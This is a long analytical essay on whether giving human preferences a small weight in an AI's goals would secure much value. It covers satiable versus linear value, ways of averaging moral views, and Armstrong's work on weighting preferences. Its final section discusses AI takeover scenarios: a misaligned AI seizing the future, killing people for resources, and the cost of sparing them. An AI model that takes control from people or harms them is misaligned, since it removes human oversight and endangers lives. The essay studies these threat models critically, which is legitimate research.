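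On a linear view, value is *separable* at large scales. Each large enough region of space and time adds its own amount of value, whatever happens in the others. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everybody's wellbeing, is the standard example. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the galaxies within reach hold about 10^22 stars, so the common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy people around a single star, scores at most about one part in 10^22. Their score of 0.0001 for it is a placeholder for a very small number. The calculation assumes that the rest of the universe would otherwise produce nothing of much value, which is natural if an AI is filling it with paperclips.

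On a linear view, value depends on how resources are arranged as well as on their quantity. Since parcels count independently, some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. It might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a short experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that nearly all other arrangements are far worse. They point to wealth, city sizes and scientific citations, where a few cases are far larger than the rest. They also cite a preliminary survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and quote Bertrand Russell's remark that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy.

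This evidence is weak. Citation counts are a poor measure of intrinsic value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves suspect Russell of exaggerating. Their argument from uncertainty is better. Even if we don't know whether a few uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, that possibility accounts for most of the average value.

The point about use mostly concerns futures that people control. Even if people controlled every galaxy, they could waste most of the achievable value by never looking for the best way to use them. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future is worth on average 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible one, leaving aside the risk of astronomical suffering. An AI with an accurate human term would avoid that kind of waste. If value grows linearly with resources, the fraction of achievable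 value it realised would equal the share of resources it gave people.

Value could also grow without limit but not in proportion to resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject views on which value grows faster than resources, because such views imply that settling space slightly sooner is worth a high risk of extinction. They also set aside views on which value grows ever more slowly but never stops, since these have most of the problems of bounded views as well as those of linear ones.

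That seems too hasty when the question is how much a partial share is worth. Suppose value grows with the logarithm of resources, as ln(1 + n), where n is the number of star systems. The common-sense utopia then achieves about 1.4 per cent of the possible value, and an ideal Milky Way achieves about 53 per cent, which makes it a mostly-great future. On this view, losing all but one of 20 billion galaxies would forfeit less than half of the possible value.

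### The utopia or the gamble

The obvious objection to linear views is that they seem fanatical. If a utopia has one part in 10^22 of the value of the best feasible future, a guarantee of that utopia is worth only a tenth as much as a one-in-10^21 chance of the best feasible future. Even much safer gambles look terrible. In a summary of their essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), Moorhouse (who posts as finm) and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10 per cent chance of a truly best-case future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuitions strongly favour the utopia, but they conclude that these intuitions are mistaken.

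They distrust them partly because people misjudge how close they are to the best they could have. Someone thinks her life would be almost perfect if she had a certain job, gets the job, and then sees plenty of room for improvement. The inhabitants of the common-sense utopia might make the same mistake on a larger scale. But somebody who gets used to paradise and can imagine something better has learned only that something better exists, not that it would be worth a nine-in-ten chance of everybody's death.

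Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that a linear view is only a ranking of outcomes, so someone who holds it can still refuse to gamble. She might believe that the gamble is better but that it is wrong to take huge risks with other people's lives. Her refusal is therefore compatible with the linear view as an account of what is good. This defence is weaker if V stands for what people would choose on reflection. Someone who would refuse the gamble for herself, with nobody else's life at stake, doesn't have linear preferences, whatever she believes about goodness.

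So the gamble gives us a reason to think that value has an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that it motivates bounded views, but argue that most of them are fussy too. Whether a bounded view is satiable depends on what the limit applies to.

### A ceiling on the value of the universe

According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, the most natural bounded view puts a ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole. On leading cosmological theories, the universe is vastly larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite. It probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can make only a minute difference to the total value. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range, so within the range humanity can affect, this view behaves like a linear one.

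Suppose the value of the universe is N/(N + K), where N is the amount of good in it and K is the amount needed to reach half the maximum value. Let K be what people could produce with twenty galaxies, a billionth of the resources within reach. If humanity is alone, those twenty galaxies are worth half of the achievable value. If other civilisations have already produced a thousand times as much good as humanity ever could, the same twenty galaxies are worth only about a billionth of the value humanity could add. Discovering such civilisations would therefore make this satiable view linear in practice, even though its formula stays the same.

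However, the argument doesn't work for every curve. If the value of the universe is instead 1 − exp(−N/K), the good that already exists reduces the value of anything humanity could add by the same factor, which cancels out when we divide by the value of the best feasible future. Twenty galaxies are therefore worth 63 per cent of the achievable value however many civilisations there are. Over a given range, this curve looks no straighter as N grows, because its curvature relative to its slope stays constant.

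The curve is also odd because it implies that, in a well-populated universe, the difference in value between a human paradise and human extinction would be almost zero in absolute terms. Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion is plausible for many ceilings on the value of the whole universe, but it depends on assumptions about both the curve and the size of the universe.

### A ceiling on what humanity adds

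In another kind of bounded view, only the difference humanity makes counts, and the value of that difference has a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. A person with this view cares about what happens inside that bubble, however many others there are. If the ceiling is very high, value still grows roughly linearly with resources over the range people can reach. But the ceiling has to be low to fit most people's intuitions about the common-sense utopia, and a low ceiling makes value satiable.

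If a utopia around one star out of 10^22 is worth 0.8, value is very satiable, and the curve 1 − exp(−s/k) needs a k of about 6 × 10^-23. The threshold weight is roughly equal to k, so an AI whose other aims are linear in resources would leave people with nothing only if it gave human preferences a weight below about 6 × 10^-23.

However, a view of this kind can rank one option above another that is better for the universe as a whole. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal chances. In one plan, humanity adds 10 units in either case, which gives an even chance of a total of 10 or 20. In another, humanity adds 1 unit if the rest contains 10 and 21 units if it contains 0, which gives an even chance of 11 or 21. The second plan is better overall, but if the value of humanity's contribution x is 1 − exp(−x/5), the first plan scores 0.86 on average and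 the second only 0.58. Economists would say that the view violates stochastic dominance.

This is a serious objection to a theory of what is impartially good, but it has less force if V represents human preferences, because people are allowed to be partial. A father can want his own children to flourish without being mistaken about how many children flourish in total. Many people may feel the same way about the human future. If so, a ceiling on humanity's own contribution describes what they want.

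### Adding up goods and bads

Even a low ceiling on humanity's contribution doesn't settle the matter, because a large future will contain some bad things as well as good ones. A view that sums them **separately** applies the bounded curve to the goods, applies it to the bads, and then adds the two results. A view that sums them **jointly** first subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the curve to what is left. If v is the curve, g the amount of good and b the amount of bad, the value of a future is

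v(g) + v(−b) with separate summing

v(g − b) with joint summing

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to one with 5 units of good and no bad. They do not specify a value curve, so suppose x units of good have value v(x) = 1 − exp(−x/2) and x units of bad have value −v(x).

| | 10 goods and 1 bad | 5 goods and no bads |
|---|---|---|
| **Summed separately** | 0.99 − 0.39 = 0.60 | 0.92 |
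| **Summed jointly** | v(9) = 0.99 | 0.92 |

With separate summing, the five extra goods add very little because five goods already bring the future near its ceiling, while the single bad counts almost in full. With joint summing, one of the ten goods cancels the bad, and the remaining nine are still better than five. The two methods disagree here, but if we stretch this curve so that five goods are worth less than about 70 per cent of the ceiling, both rank the future with ten goods and one bad higher.

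Summing goods and bads separately leads to an extreme concern with bads. Suppose a civilisation fills all 10^22 stars with flourishing lives, except for one star system that is as bad as the common-sense utopia is good. If the utopia is worth 0.8 and goods and bads count symmetrically, this future is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the utopia alone would be four times better. One star in 10^22 is the same fraction as about four millionths of a cent out of the world's present wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at 400 trillion dollars. If bads weigh more heavily than goods, or have no limit, even less is enough to spoil the future.

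If an AI gives human preferences only partial weight, V therefore depends on more than the human share of resources. On this view, an AI could give people twenty galaxies to live in splendidly and still leave them with little value if its projects elsewhere involved suffering in one other star system.

However, it isn't clear what should count as a single good or bad under separate summing. In a comment on MacAskill and finm's summary, a reader called OscarD asks whether the unit is a moment, a whole life or a galaxy. If it is a moment, a happy person who has toothache for an afternoon contributes some bad. If it is a life, the same person contributes only good. The utopia of a hundred billion people may therefore contain a great deal of bad or none at all, depending on the unit, which the theory doesn't specify.

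Joint summing avoids this, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that it probably gives an easygoing view. But they object that it makes a future's value far too sensitive to small changes in the balance of goods and bads. If one good cancels one bad, a million galaxies full of goods and a million full of bads sum to zero, which is no better than extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around just one more star would then be enough for a mostly-great future.

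OscarD suggests avoiding this problem by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of the population that levels off as the population grows. In the example, adding one happy star system to two million galaxies raises the average by about a billionth of a billionth, so the value of the future barely changes. MacAskill replies that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a similar view, and agrees that it solves the problem. He adds that the view still becomes linear unless it excludes the rest of the universe, that it isn't separable, and that it would probably make early extinction look very good.

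The remark about extinction applies to other views with a ceiling but no floor. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000. A one-in-10,001 chance of the worst then cancels out a near-certainty of the best, and anyone who thinks the worst is more likely than that should hope for extinction. A floor creates different problems. When a world already contains so much bad that its value is close to the floor, further bads hardly count. If the view sums goods and bads separately, it would then accept any amount of additional suffering in exchange for a little happiness.

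Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the only easygoing views are a narrow group that put a low ceiling on humanity's own contribution and sum goods and bads jointly. But we can't infer how likely each view is from the number of branches in a classification. This branch gives the answer about the utopia that most people find obvious. It also has serious faults, but so does a view that would give up paradise for a one-in-10^21 chance of something better. Their argument shows that every position here has serious faults, and readers can reasonably disagree about which faults to accept.

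### What people want for themselves

People who have never thought about ethics on a cosmic scale still want health, good company, time, freedom and a safe future for their children. One star system could provide far more of these than anyone could use. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a moral view based on such wishes, "easygoing liberalism", which holds that a future is mostly great if everybody is rich and free enough to live as they want.

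Two of their objections apply here. The first is that a society in which everybody is content might still be doing something terrible, for example to digital minds that it treats as property. The second is that people may not run out of wishes. MacAskill suggests that very rich people could develop self-interested wishes that are nearly linear in resources, such as a wish to collect galaxies like stamps. He observes that billionaires give away only a slightly larger fraction of their wealth than the middle class does. He also expects many groups to start valuing resources linearly once they have satisfied the wishes that level off.

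The evidence about billionaires shows only that they still have other uses for money. They may hold on to wealth to keep control of a company or to be richer than their rivals. If people want galaxies in order to have more than their neighbours, one person's gain is another's loss, and having more galaxies in total doesn't make them better off as a group.

More importantly, a wish can be linear in resources without being worth much. If a thousandth of an AI's other aims is linear, that thousandth can absorb nearly all the resources. A linear part of the same size in human values does much less harm. If V is 99.9 per cent satiable and 0.1 per cent linear, an AI that gives people seven billionths of the universe still secures about 99.8 per cent of the achievable value, because the missing galaxies are worth only 0.1 per cent of it.

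The collector may spend all her time pursuing more galaxies because she already has everything else. To find out how much they matter to her, we would have to ask what risk of extinction she would accept to get them. If she wouldn't accept even a one-in-a-thousand risk for the whole universe, her preferences are almost entirely satiable. MacAskill's prediction about linear wishes may well be right, and it bears on what people would fight or bargain over, but it doesn't show that most of the value lies in the distant galaxies.

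Moorhouse himself leaves room for a satiable view. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session on the series, he describes someone who wants her "neck of the woods" to go well and the rest of the future to avoid anything morally repugnant. She expects to have no influence over almost all of the universe but is still confident of a great future. Moorhouse says the essays make such views look less tenable than they first appear, but he calls the views "not totally doomed". A partially aligned AI could suit her very well, as long as its other aims involved nothing repugnant.

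All this concerns what people want now, while full alignment refers to what they would want on idealised reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against inferring one from the other. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. People today have reflected very little and may be at the ten-metre stage. With more reflection, some might become utilitarians who want to fill the galaxies, and others might become more attached to a small and familiar world. People's present wishes are mostly satiable, which is some evidence about V, but it would be stronger evidence if they had already thought the matter through.

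### When we aren't sure which view is right

Someone who finds several of these views plausible might try to average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three kinds of utilitarianism and give each a probability of one third.

| | No bounds | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
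| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average score of the common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53 (the essay gives 54 per cent, apparently a slip). A guaranteed common-sense utopia is therefore as good as a 53 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 47 per cent chance of extinction. It counts as mostly great even for someone who gives the linear view a one-third chance of being right.

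This average assumes that the distance from extinction to the best feasible future is the same on all three views. The views don't require this, because the unit of each scale is arbitrary. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a pairwise method based on outcomes that seem to have the same value on two views. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper bound both count bads in proportion to their amount, so the worst future is plausibly equally bad on both. The best future is plausibly equally good on the two bounded views. To satisfy both conditions with the numbers in the table, we have to multiply every score on the unbounded view by 10,000 before averaging. The utopia then scores 0.00026 instead of 0.53.

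They test the methods on two options. The safe option has a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The next table shows the scores calculated from the figures above, with dystopia treated as the worst feasible future and, after averaging, extinction set at 0 and the best future at 1.

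| What the views agree on | Common-sense utopia | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Distance from worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Distance from worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 0.00026 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The safe option wins only on the scale that looked most natural, and it wins there because the worst future scores −10,000. If we replace the chance of dystopia with extra extinction risk, the ambitious option scores 0.7 on that scale and wins there too. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's own calculations, variance normalisation, which gives every view the same spread of scores, puts the safe option slightly ahead.

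They reject every scale that rests on two fixed extremes, because such scales shift as the known universe grows, just as the AI's weight shifted when it learned to reach other galaxies. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than had been thought. Someone using such a scale should then have cut the unbounded view's influence on familiar choices by a factor of more than a billion, which seems absurd. The methods they find more plausible give the unbounded view more influence over the choice between good futures, so they think an unsure person should lean towards being fussy.

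Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a possible reply in a note. If we didn't know what the world was like, people who hold the unbounded view would want most of their influence to be in the worlds where people could create the most value, perhaps an infinite amount. The view might then deserve very little influence in our world.

Carl Shulman and MacAskill have a similar dispute about what people should work on. Commenting on MacAskill and finm's summary, Shulman argues that we should concentrate on the possibility that a near-best future is easy to reach. If it is hard, he says, even a tenfold improvement might only take us from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth, whereas if it is easy, preventing a catastrophe gets us the whole optimum. MacAskill agrees if a near-best future is easy to reach because people will come to agree on what is good and pursue it. He disagrees if it is easy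 to reach because value is bounded, since 100 per cent on a bounded view need not be the same amount of value as 100 per cent on a linear view.

The choice of scale matters just as much when we judge a partially aligned AI. Suppose an AI gives human preferences a weight of one in a million and leaves people with about 138 galaxies, and its other aims are linear and create nothing good or bad. This outcome has practically all of the achievable value on the two bounded views, but only seven billionths of it on the unbounded view. For someone who thinks the three views equally likely, the AI has secured two thirds of the achievable value if the distance from extinction to the best future is the same on every view, but only 0.02% by the pairwise method.

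## Does it matter how human preferences are weighed against one another?

So far, the human term H has been a single number. But people want many things, some of which conflict, and whoever builds H has to decide how much weight each one gets. Even an AI that cared only about H could get this balance wrong. If small errors in the balance were ruinous, giving full weight to human preferences would achieve little value.

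Stuart Armstrong, who works on how an AI could learn human values, thinks the balance between human preferences can vary a great deal without disaster. His research agenda starts from people's simple judgements that one thing is better than another, and the picture of the world they had in mind when making them. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* explains that the agenda would combine these into one utility function and use people's views about how to reason to settle some of the conflicts. Nobody expects the result to be exactly right, so Armstrong's approach depends on approximate answers being good enough.

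### Preferences against pleasure

In his example, Up measures how far people get what they prefer and Uh measures how much pleasure they feel. An AI maximises

U(q) = q × Up + (1 − q) × Uh

At q = 5 per cent, people are generally happy, and the AI follows their other preferences when this doesn't make them unhappy. At q = 95 per cent, people get whatever they prefer unless it would cause them huge misery. Over the whole future of the universe, the two settings could lead to very different outcomes. Armstrong thinks both would be acceptable, and that few of us would risk the survival of the universe to move q within this range.

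He worries that as q approaches 0, people feel happy but their wishes no longer affect anything, and that as q approaches 1, they might get everything they choose and always be miserable. Most people are partly protected from that misery because their preferences include pleasure, but a person with depression can be miserable and still unwilling to choose anything else.

The example assumes that pleasure and preferences conflict. If people could take a pill that made them happy while they pursued all their other preferences, the AI would maximise both terms at any q between the extremes.

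One reader objected that this was too vague, because if q near 0 is a disaster, 5 per cent might be near enough to be one too. Suppose that lowering q from 100 to 5 per cent halves Up, and that Up is the correct utility function. On a scale from extinction to the best feasible future, losing half the value is as bad as a 50 per cent risk of extinction, which hardly anybody would call acceptable.

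Whether 5 per cent is too low depends on how sharply the two terms conflict. Let p and h be preference satisfaction and pleasure as fractions of their maximums, and suppose the AI can reach any combination for which

p^n + h^n ≤ 1

At n = 1, every gain in one reduces the other by the same amount. At n = 10 the conflict is mild, and people can have 93 per cent of both. The table shows how much preference satisfaction people get when the AI maximises qp + (1 − q)h.

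| Conflict | q = 5% | q = 50% | q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 0% | any amount | 100% |
| n = 2 | 5% | 71% | 99.9% |
| n = 5 | 48% | 87% | 99.5% |
| n = 10 | 72% | 93% | 99.6% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Pleasure follows the same pattern in reverse. At n = 10, Armstrong looks right, because q has to fall to about 0.2 per cent before people lose half of what they prefer. At n = 5, the loss is roughly what the objector imagined. At n = 1, setting q to 5 per cent satisfies people's preferences no better than setting it to zero, just as a minority weight secured nothing when two linear terms competed for resources.

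The conflict may grow sharper as technology improves. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that good health serves both pleasure and preferences, so people who care about either can agree on it today. But as an AI optimised a life further for pleasure, that life might become more like undifferentiated bliss, with fewer meaningful preferences in it. A life optimised for preferences would look quite different. In the table's terms, n may be high now but much lower for an AI that can rebuild people from scratch.

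Armstrong replied that he found it hard to make sense of a "correct" utility function here. People have a bit of Up and a bit of Uh, and nothing about them fixes a true value of q. We can only judge a value of q by the rest of our preferences, which are just as underdefined. He added that losing something they care about bothers people much more than gaining it pleases them. Since maximising one preference tends to push the others to extremes, a mixture captures what people want better than any single preference does. An extreme answer might still be correct under some formal theory, but Armstrong sees no reason to follow such a theory, because doing so would mean rejecting the preferences people actually have.

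This deals with q = 0 and q = 1 better than with 5 per cent. Armstrong admitted that his case against going very close to the extremes was "wishywashy". He thinks what matters is that every preference gets some positive traction, and that a smooth minimum might ensure this better than a sum. With a soft minimum of the kind described earlier, a 5 per cent weight secured 35 per cent of the resources even when the two terms were linear and in full conflict, which supports his suggestion about the smooth minimum.

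Dropping the assumption of a true q doesn't remove the objection either. If n = 2 and extinction counts as 0 for both terms, someone who cares equally about pleasure and preferences would judge that the outcome at q = 5 per cent achieves 74 per cent of the achievable value. Someone who gives preferences 95 per cent of the weight would put it at about 10 per cent, and should accept an extinction risk of nearly 90 per cent to have q moved to the other end of its range. With n = 10, that same person would put it at 75 per cent.

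So Armstrong must assume either that the conflict is mild or that very few people would, on reflection, hold a standard near an extreme. His remark that few of us would risk the universe over q is some evidence for this, although it may only show that people think both futures are wonderful and don't ask how much better one is. The objector must assume that there is a correct standard, that it might lie at an extreme, and that the conflict is sharp enough for 5 per cent to halve its value.

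The units matter too. If we multiply the pleasure scale by 19, an even balance becomes a q of 5 per cent. Armstrong's range from 5 to 95 per cent therefore covers a 361-fold difference in the relative weight of the two terms. If he is right about that range, a designer who aimed for an even balance could misjudge the units by a factor of 19 in either direction and still produce an acceptable future.

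### Keeping people's quirks

A designer also has to decide what to do with preferences that look like mistakes. Armstrong prefers to keep them, while many philosophers would remove them. He worries more about losing a valid preference than about promoting a bias, and he argues in *The low cost of human preference incoherence* that keeping them also sacrifices little value.

He compares a quirk to a one-off price control on bread. Bakeries get round the rule by shrinking loaves and making more things that resemble cake, so customers end up only slightly worse off. A government that kept adding rules about loaf size, loaf quality and the price of cake could do much more damage, but quirks are too incoherent to close every gap. Unlike a law, they also have to compete with people's other preferences.

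Governments already work around some quirks in human preferences. Most people hate weighing one life against another, yet health systems do it all the time, spreading the decisions through a bureaucracy so that no individual feels the full pain of one. The fear of terrorism does more harm, since it draws effort away from deaths that would be easier to prevent. Armstrong thinks a capable AI could satisfy this fear with cheap and spectacular security theatre while putting nearly all its effort into saving lives. The AI might also calm people's visceral reaction to attacks, which would make the attacks less effective.

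He calls the analogy weak, but a more direct argument supports him. If a quirk is scaled from 0 to 1, like any other term, and has 1 per cent of the weight, the AI will give up at most about 1 per cent of everything else to satisfy it. But this limit depends on the total weight of all quirks. Fifty quirks with 1 per cent each together have half the weight, and the AI might then sacrifice everything else to them.

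Commenters worried instead that an AI able to work around biases could also work around real preferences. Armstrong replied that the AI would satisfy those preferences while doing so. One commenter imagined someone who wants something sweet, mistakenly believes cucumbers are sweet, asks for a cucumber and gets one. Armstrong thought a quirk was more like wanting something sweet except between two and three in the afternoon, which a shop can deal with by keeping the person out for that hour.

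Both kinds of case exist, and the AI has to tell them apart. Security theatre satisfies people's wish to feel safe, but it frustrates any wish they have not to be fooled. If the wish not to be fooled is vague and has little weight, the AI can get round it as easily as any bias.

### Is full alignment a single target?

Armstrong's reply raises a problem for the scale itself. If the kind of idealised reflection Yudkowsky proposed doesn't settle even the balance between pleasure and other preferences, there may be many fully aligned futures, each poor by the standards of the others.

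MacAskill and Moorhouse think that people will probably still disagree after reflection unless there are moral truths for them to find. Suppose two people reflect for a long time and both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including experiences nobody has ever had. Derek Parfit observed that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. Many people also value hard exercise and sad films without finding the experiences attractive, so how strongly an experience attracts people may not be a good measure either.

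MacAskill and Moorhouse call such open choices free parameters, and people who aren't utilitarians face many more of them. They also have to decide whether anything matters besides wellbeing, how to trade off one good against another, and, if returns diminish, the exact shape of the curve. The last of these is the question of whether human value is satiable, which determines how much a small weight on human preferences is worth. People may still disagree about it after reflection.

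Someone who reflects must also choose how to do it: how to resolve contradictions between her beliefs, how much to trust a strong intuition against a simple theory, and how far she is willing to move from her starting views. In a note, Forethought models reflection as a random walk from a common starting point. In this model, a hundred times as much reflection takes each person ten times as far from the start, and any two people end up, on average, about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the start.

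New technology can turn a slight difference in values into a large one. Two people may both want to stay healthy, one because she wants to function well and the other because he wants to keep the body he has. Today they go to the same doctor. Once machines can replace every organ, she may be happy to become a cyborg, while he may be horrified. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* suggests this with a similar example.

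If there are moral truths, people are more likely to agree eventually, and the correct view gives V a fixed meaning. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that view to strike most people as weird or even alien. People might learn it and not act on it, or they might prefer not to learn it if believing it would change what they want. What is best would then differ from what people would choose on reflection, and an AI could be fully aligned with only one of the two.

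Disagreement reduces achievable value much less if values are satiable. Suppose that reflection leaves humanity in ten equal camps, each with linear values, and that whatever one camp builds is worthless to the rest. If an AI divides the universe equally, every camp gets 10 per cent of what it could have had. If the AI instead maximises the weighted sum of the ten camps' values, a camp with slightly more weight than the others gets everything. But if each camp needs only a billionth of the universe, all of them can have practically everything they want.

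Given these considerations, MacAskill guesses that a future in which humanity survives would achieve 5 to 10 per cent of the achievable value on average. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he had put the figure below 1 per cent. Some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* moved him close to 10 per cent, and closer analysis then lowered his estimate slightly. He is more hopeful that a minority will find the right view and trade with everybody else than that people will generally agree. He didn't derive the figure from a model. Because it is an average, it could describe a small chance of a near-best future and a large chance of a poor one.

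Given this estimate, we should compare a partially aligned AI with the average future in which people survive, rather than with the best achievable future. If human value is linear, an AI that reliably used 15 per cent of the universe in the best possible way would achieve only 15 per cent of the possible value, but this would still exceed MacAskill's average for a future in which people survive. An AI that used a billionth of the universe in this way would fall far below that average.

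### Are other people misaligned too?

*An even deeper atheism* (Joe Carlsmith, 2024) presents an extreme version of the worry about disagreement. A common argument for fearing AI is that a slightly wrong utility function may agree with the right one about familiar options but bear no relation to it on the extreme options open to a very powerful agent. Carlsmith points out that this argument sets no minimum size for the difference. Since people's values also differ, he asks why the argument doesn't give us reason to fear other people too.

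Carlsmith gives several examples of conflicting human values, some from his own circle. Yudkowsky thinks a future would be worthless if it repeated one perfect experience forever, or if everybody lived inside a machine that fed them pleasant illusions. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with such a future. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, read the same blogs and think in much the same way, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Classical utilitarians might also split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, each of which sees the others' ideal universe as little better than one full of paperclips. Many people mainly want good things for themselves and their families, which puts them at odds with everyone who wants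 the same for theirs.

Carlsmith calls the idea that people would agree after enough reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". People's selfish wishes might also level off once they were rich, so that they acted more on impartial values. He asks whether we couldn't then give an AI values that level off too.

Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that a person can't trust even her own future self, since a book or a love affair might change her values a little. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would. He suspects the trouble comes from asking what would happen if some agent became dictator of everything. People have never shared a single utility function, and they live together partly because checks and balances keep anyone from gaining absolute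 power. He adds that a balance of power isn't enough, because a world of many competing AIs could still have no place for people.

One reader, in a comment that begins *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, denies that people have true values hidden inside them. To extract values from a person, we have to choose which atoms belong to her and what to do when she says different things on different days. This view is close to Armstrong's, and it weakens the argument that any departure from the true values is fatal. It also implies that the fraction of achievable value has no unique meaning.

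Another commenter objected that if adding powerful agents with different values made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would too. Yet few people would be better off on an Earth with 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion, although each would have a larger share of power. This is a good reply to anyone who fears every agent with different values, but it doesn't apply to a dictator. A third commenter answered that people in ordinary life have overlapping concerns, such as keeping oxygen in the atmosphere, and that most of them care about one another. Alice's everyday actions seldom harm Bob, but he might still be appalled by what she would do if she controlled every galaxy.

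The most promising reply is that people's values may refer to one another. If part of what Alice wants is for Bob to get what *he* wants, her values needn't otherwise resemble his. Bob then does well however hard an AI optimises for Alice, provided she gives his wishes enough weight. If she values both his wishes and her own projects linearly, and his wishes less, he gets nothing. Some readers told MacAskill and Moorhouse that they expected to go on caring about other people's wishes after reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared this to a six-year-old's certainty that she and a classmate will be best friends for ever. That seems too dismissive, because many people keep their concern for others through large changes in their other beliefs.

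One commenter imagines a world in which everybody wants plenty of tasty food and nobody minds if others starve. Each person's values are worthless to everyone else, yet all of them would agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. Each needs the AI to give their values some weight, but not all of it. This works because a person can eat only so much. If an AI divided 20 billion galaxies equally among 8 billion people, each would get two and a half, far more than anyone needs for food. But someone who wanted to fill the universe with her own idea of perfect pleasure would get only one part in 8 billion of what she wanted.

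## Would a minute weight keep people alive and well?

When an AI takes control of the future, the people alive at the time may die, and the reachable universe may lose most of its potential value. A minute weight on human preferences could prevent the deaths without preventing the loss of value. Suppose an AI leaves eight billion people the solar system and uses the other 10^22 stars for aims that create nothing people value. Everyone might be richer and healthier than anyone is today. Like the common-sense utopia, this future could score 0.8 if the value humanity can add has a low ceiling, but almost nothing if value is proportional to resources.

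Carl Shulman, commenting on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He concluded that telling them AI will kill everybody would mislead them if the real danger were the loss of the galaxies. Soares doubted that most people have these priorities. He thought many would claim to, then realise on reflection that they were mistaken.

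### What it costs to leave people alone

Soares gives several reasons why an AI that put no weight on people would probably kill them. Plants and animals store energy that an AI could burn. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze whether or not the AI had a use for people's bodies. And people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival. Shulman replied to this last point that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person using much less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI that cared very slightly about people might use that much to guard them rather than kill them, though a wholly indifferent AI would have no reason to.

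Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed in another comment on the essay that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. Most of the gain comes from saving time. An AI that industrialised as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and Christiano thought that keeping Earth habitable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. The energy in the biosphere is negligible by comparison.

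A month's delay matters because the universe is expanding. The most distant galaxies that a probe leaving today could reach are about 16 billion light-years away, and this boundary moves inwards by about one light-year for each year of delay. The volume inside it therefore shrinks by about three parts in 16 billion a year, or 1.9 × 10^-10. Out of 20 billion galaxies, the AI would lose about four by waiting a year and about a third of one by waiting a month. The month's loss is about 16 trillionths of everything it could reach, which is within Christiano's range.

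Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives similar estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He expects that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI might still boil the oceans after moving everyone into shelters. Preserving Earth would take more resources, though probably still less than a billionth of the total. Keeping people only as *uploads*, digital copies of their brains that run on computers, would take the least, perhaps a trillionth, which corresponds to a delay of about two days. Soares thinks most people would call that death. Greenblatt counts uploading as survival only if the person consents or would accept it on reflection.

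These are the losses from keeping people alive, and keeping them well would add almost nothing. For a patient AI, a month's delay loses about 160 billion times as much value as letting people keep one star afterwards. An AI that cared enough to wait could therefore make people extremely rich while giving up almost nothing more. Whether it would do so depends on what it wants for them.

### Why cheapness isn't enough

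Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), argues against expecting superintelligences to leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for it in a Dyson sphere would reduce the sunlight an AI could collect by that fraction. Yudkowsky compares this to the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is $77, and notes that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it.

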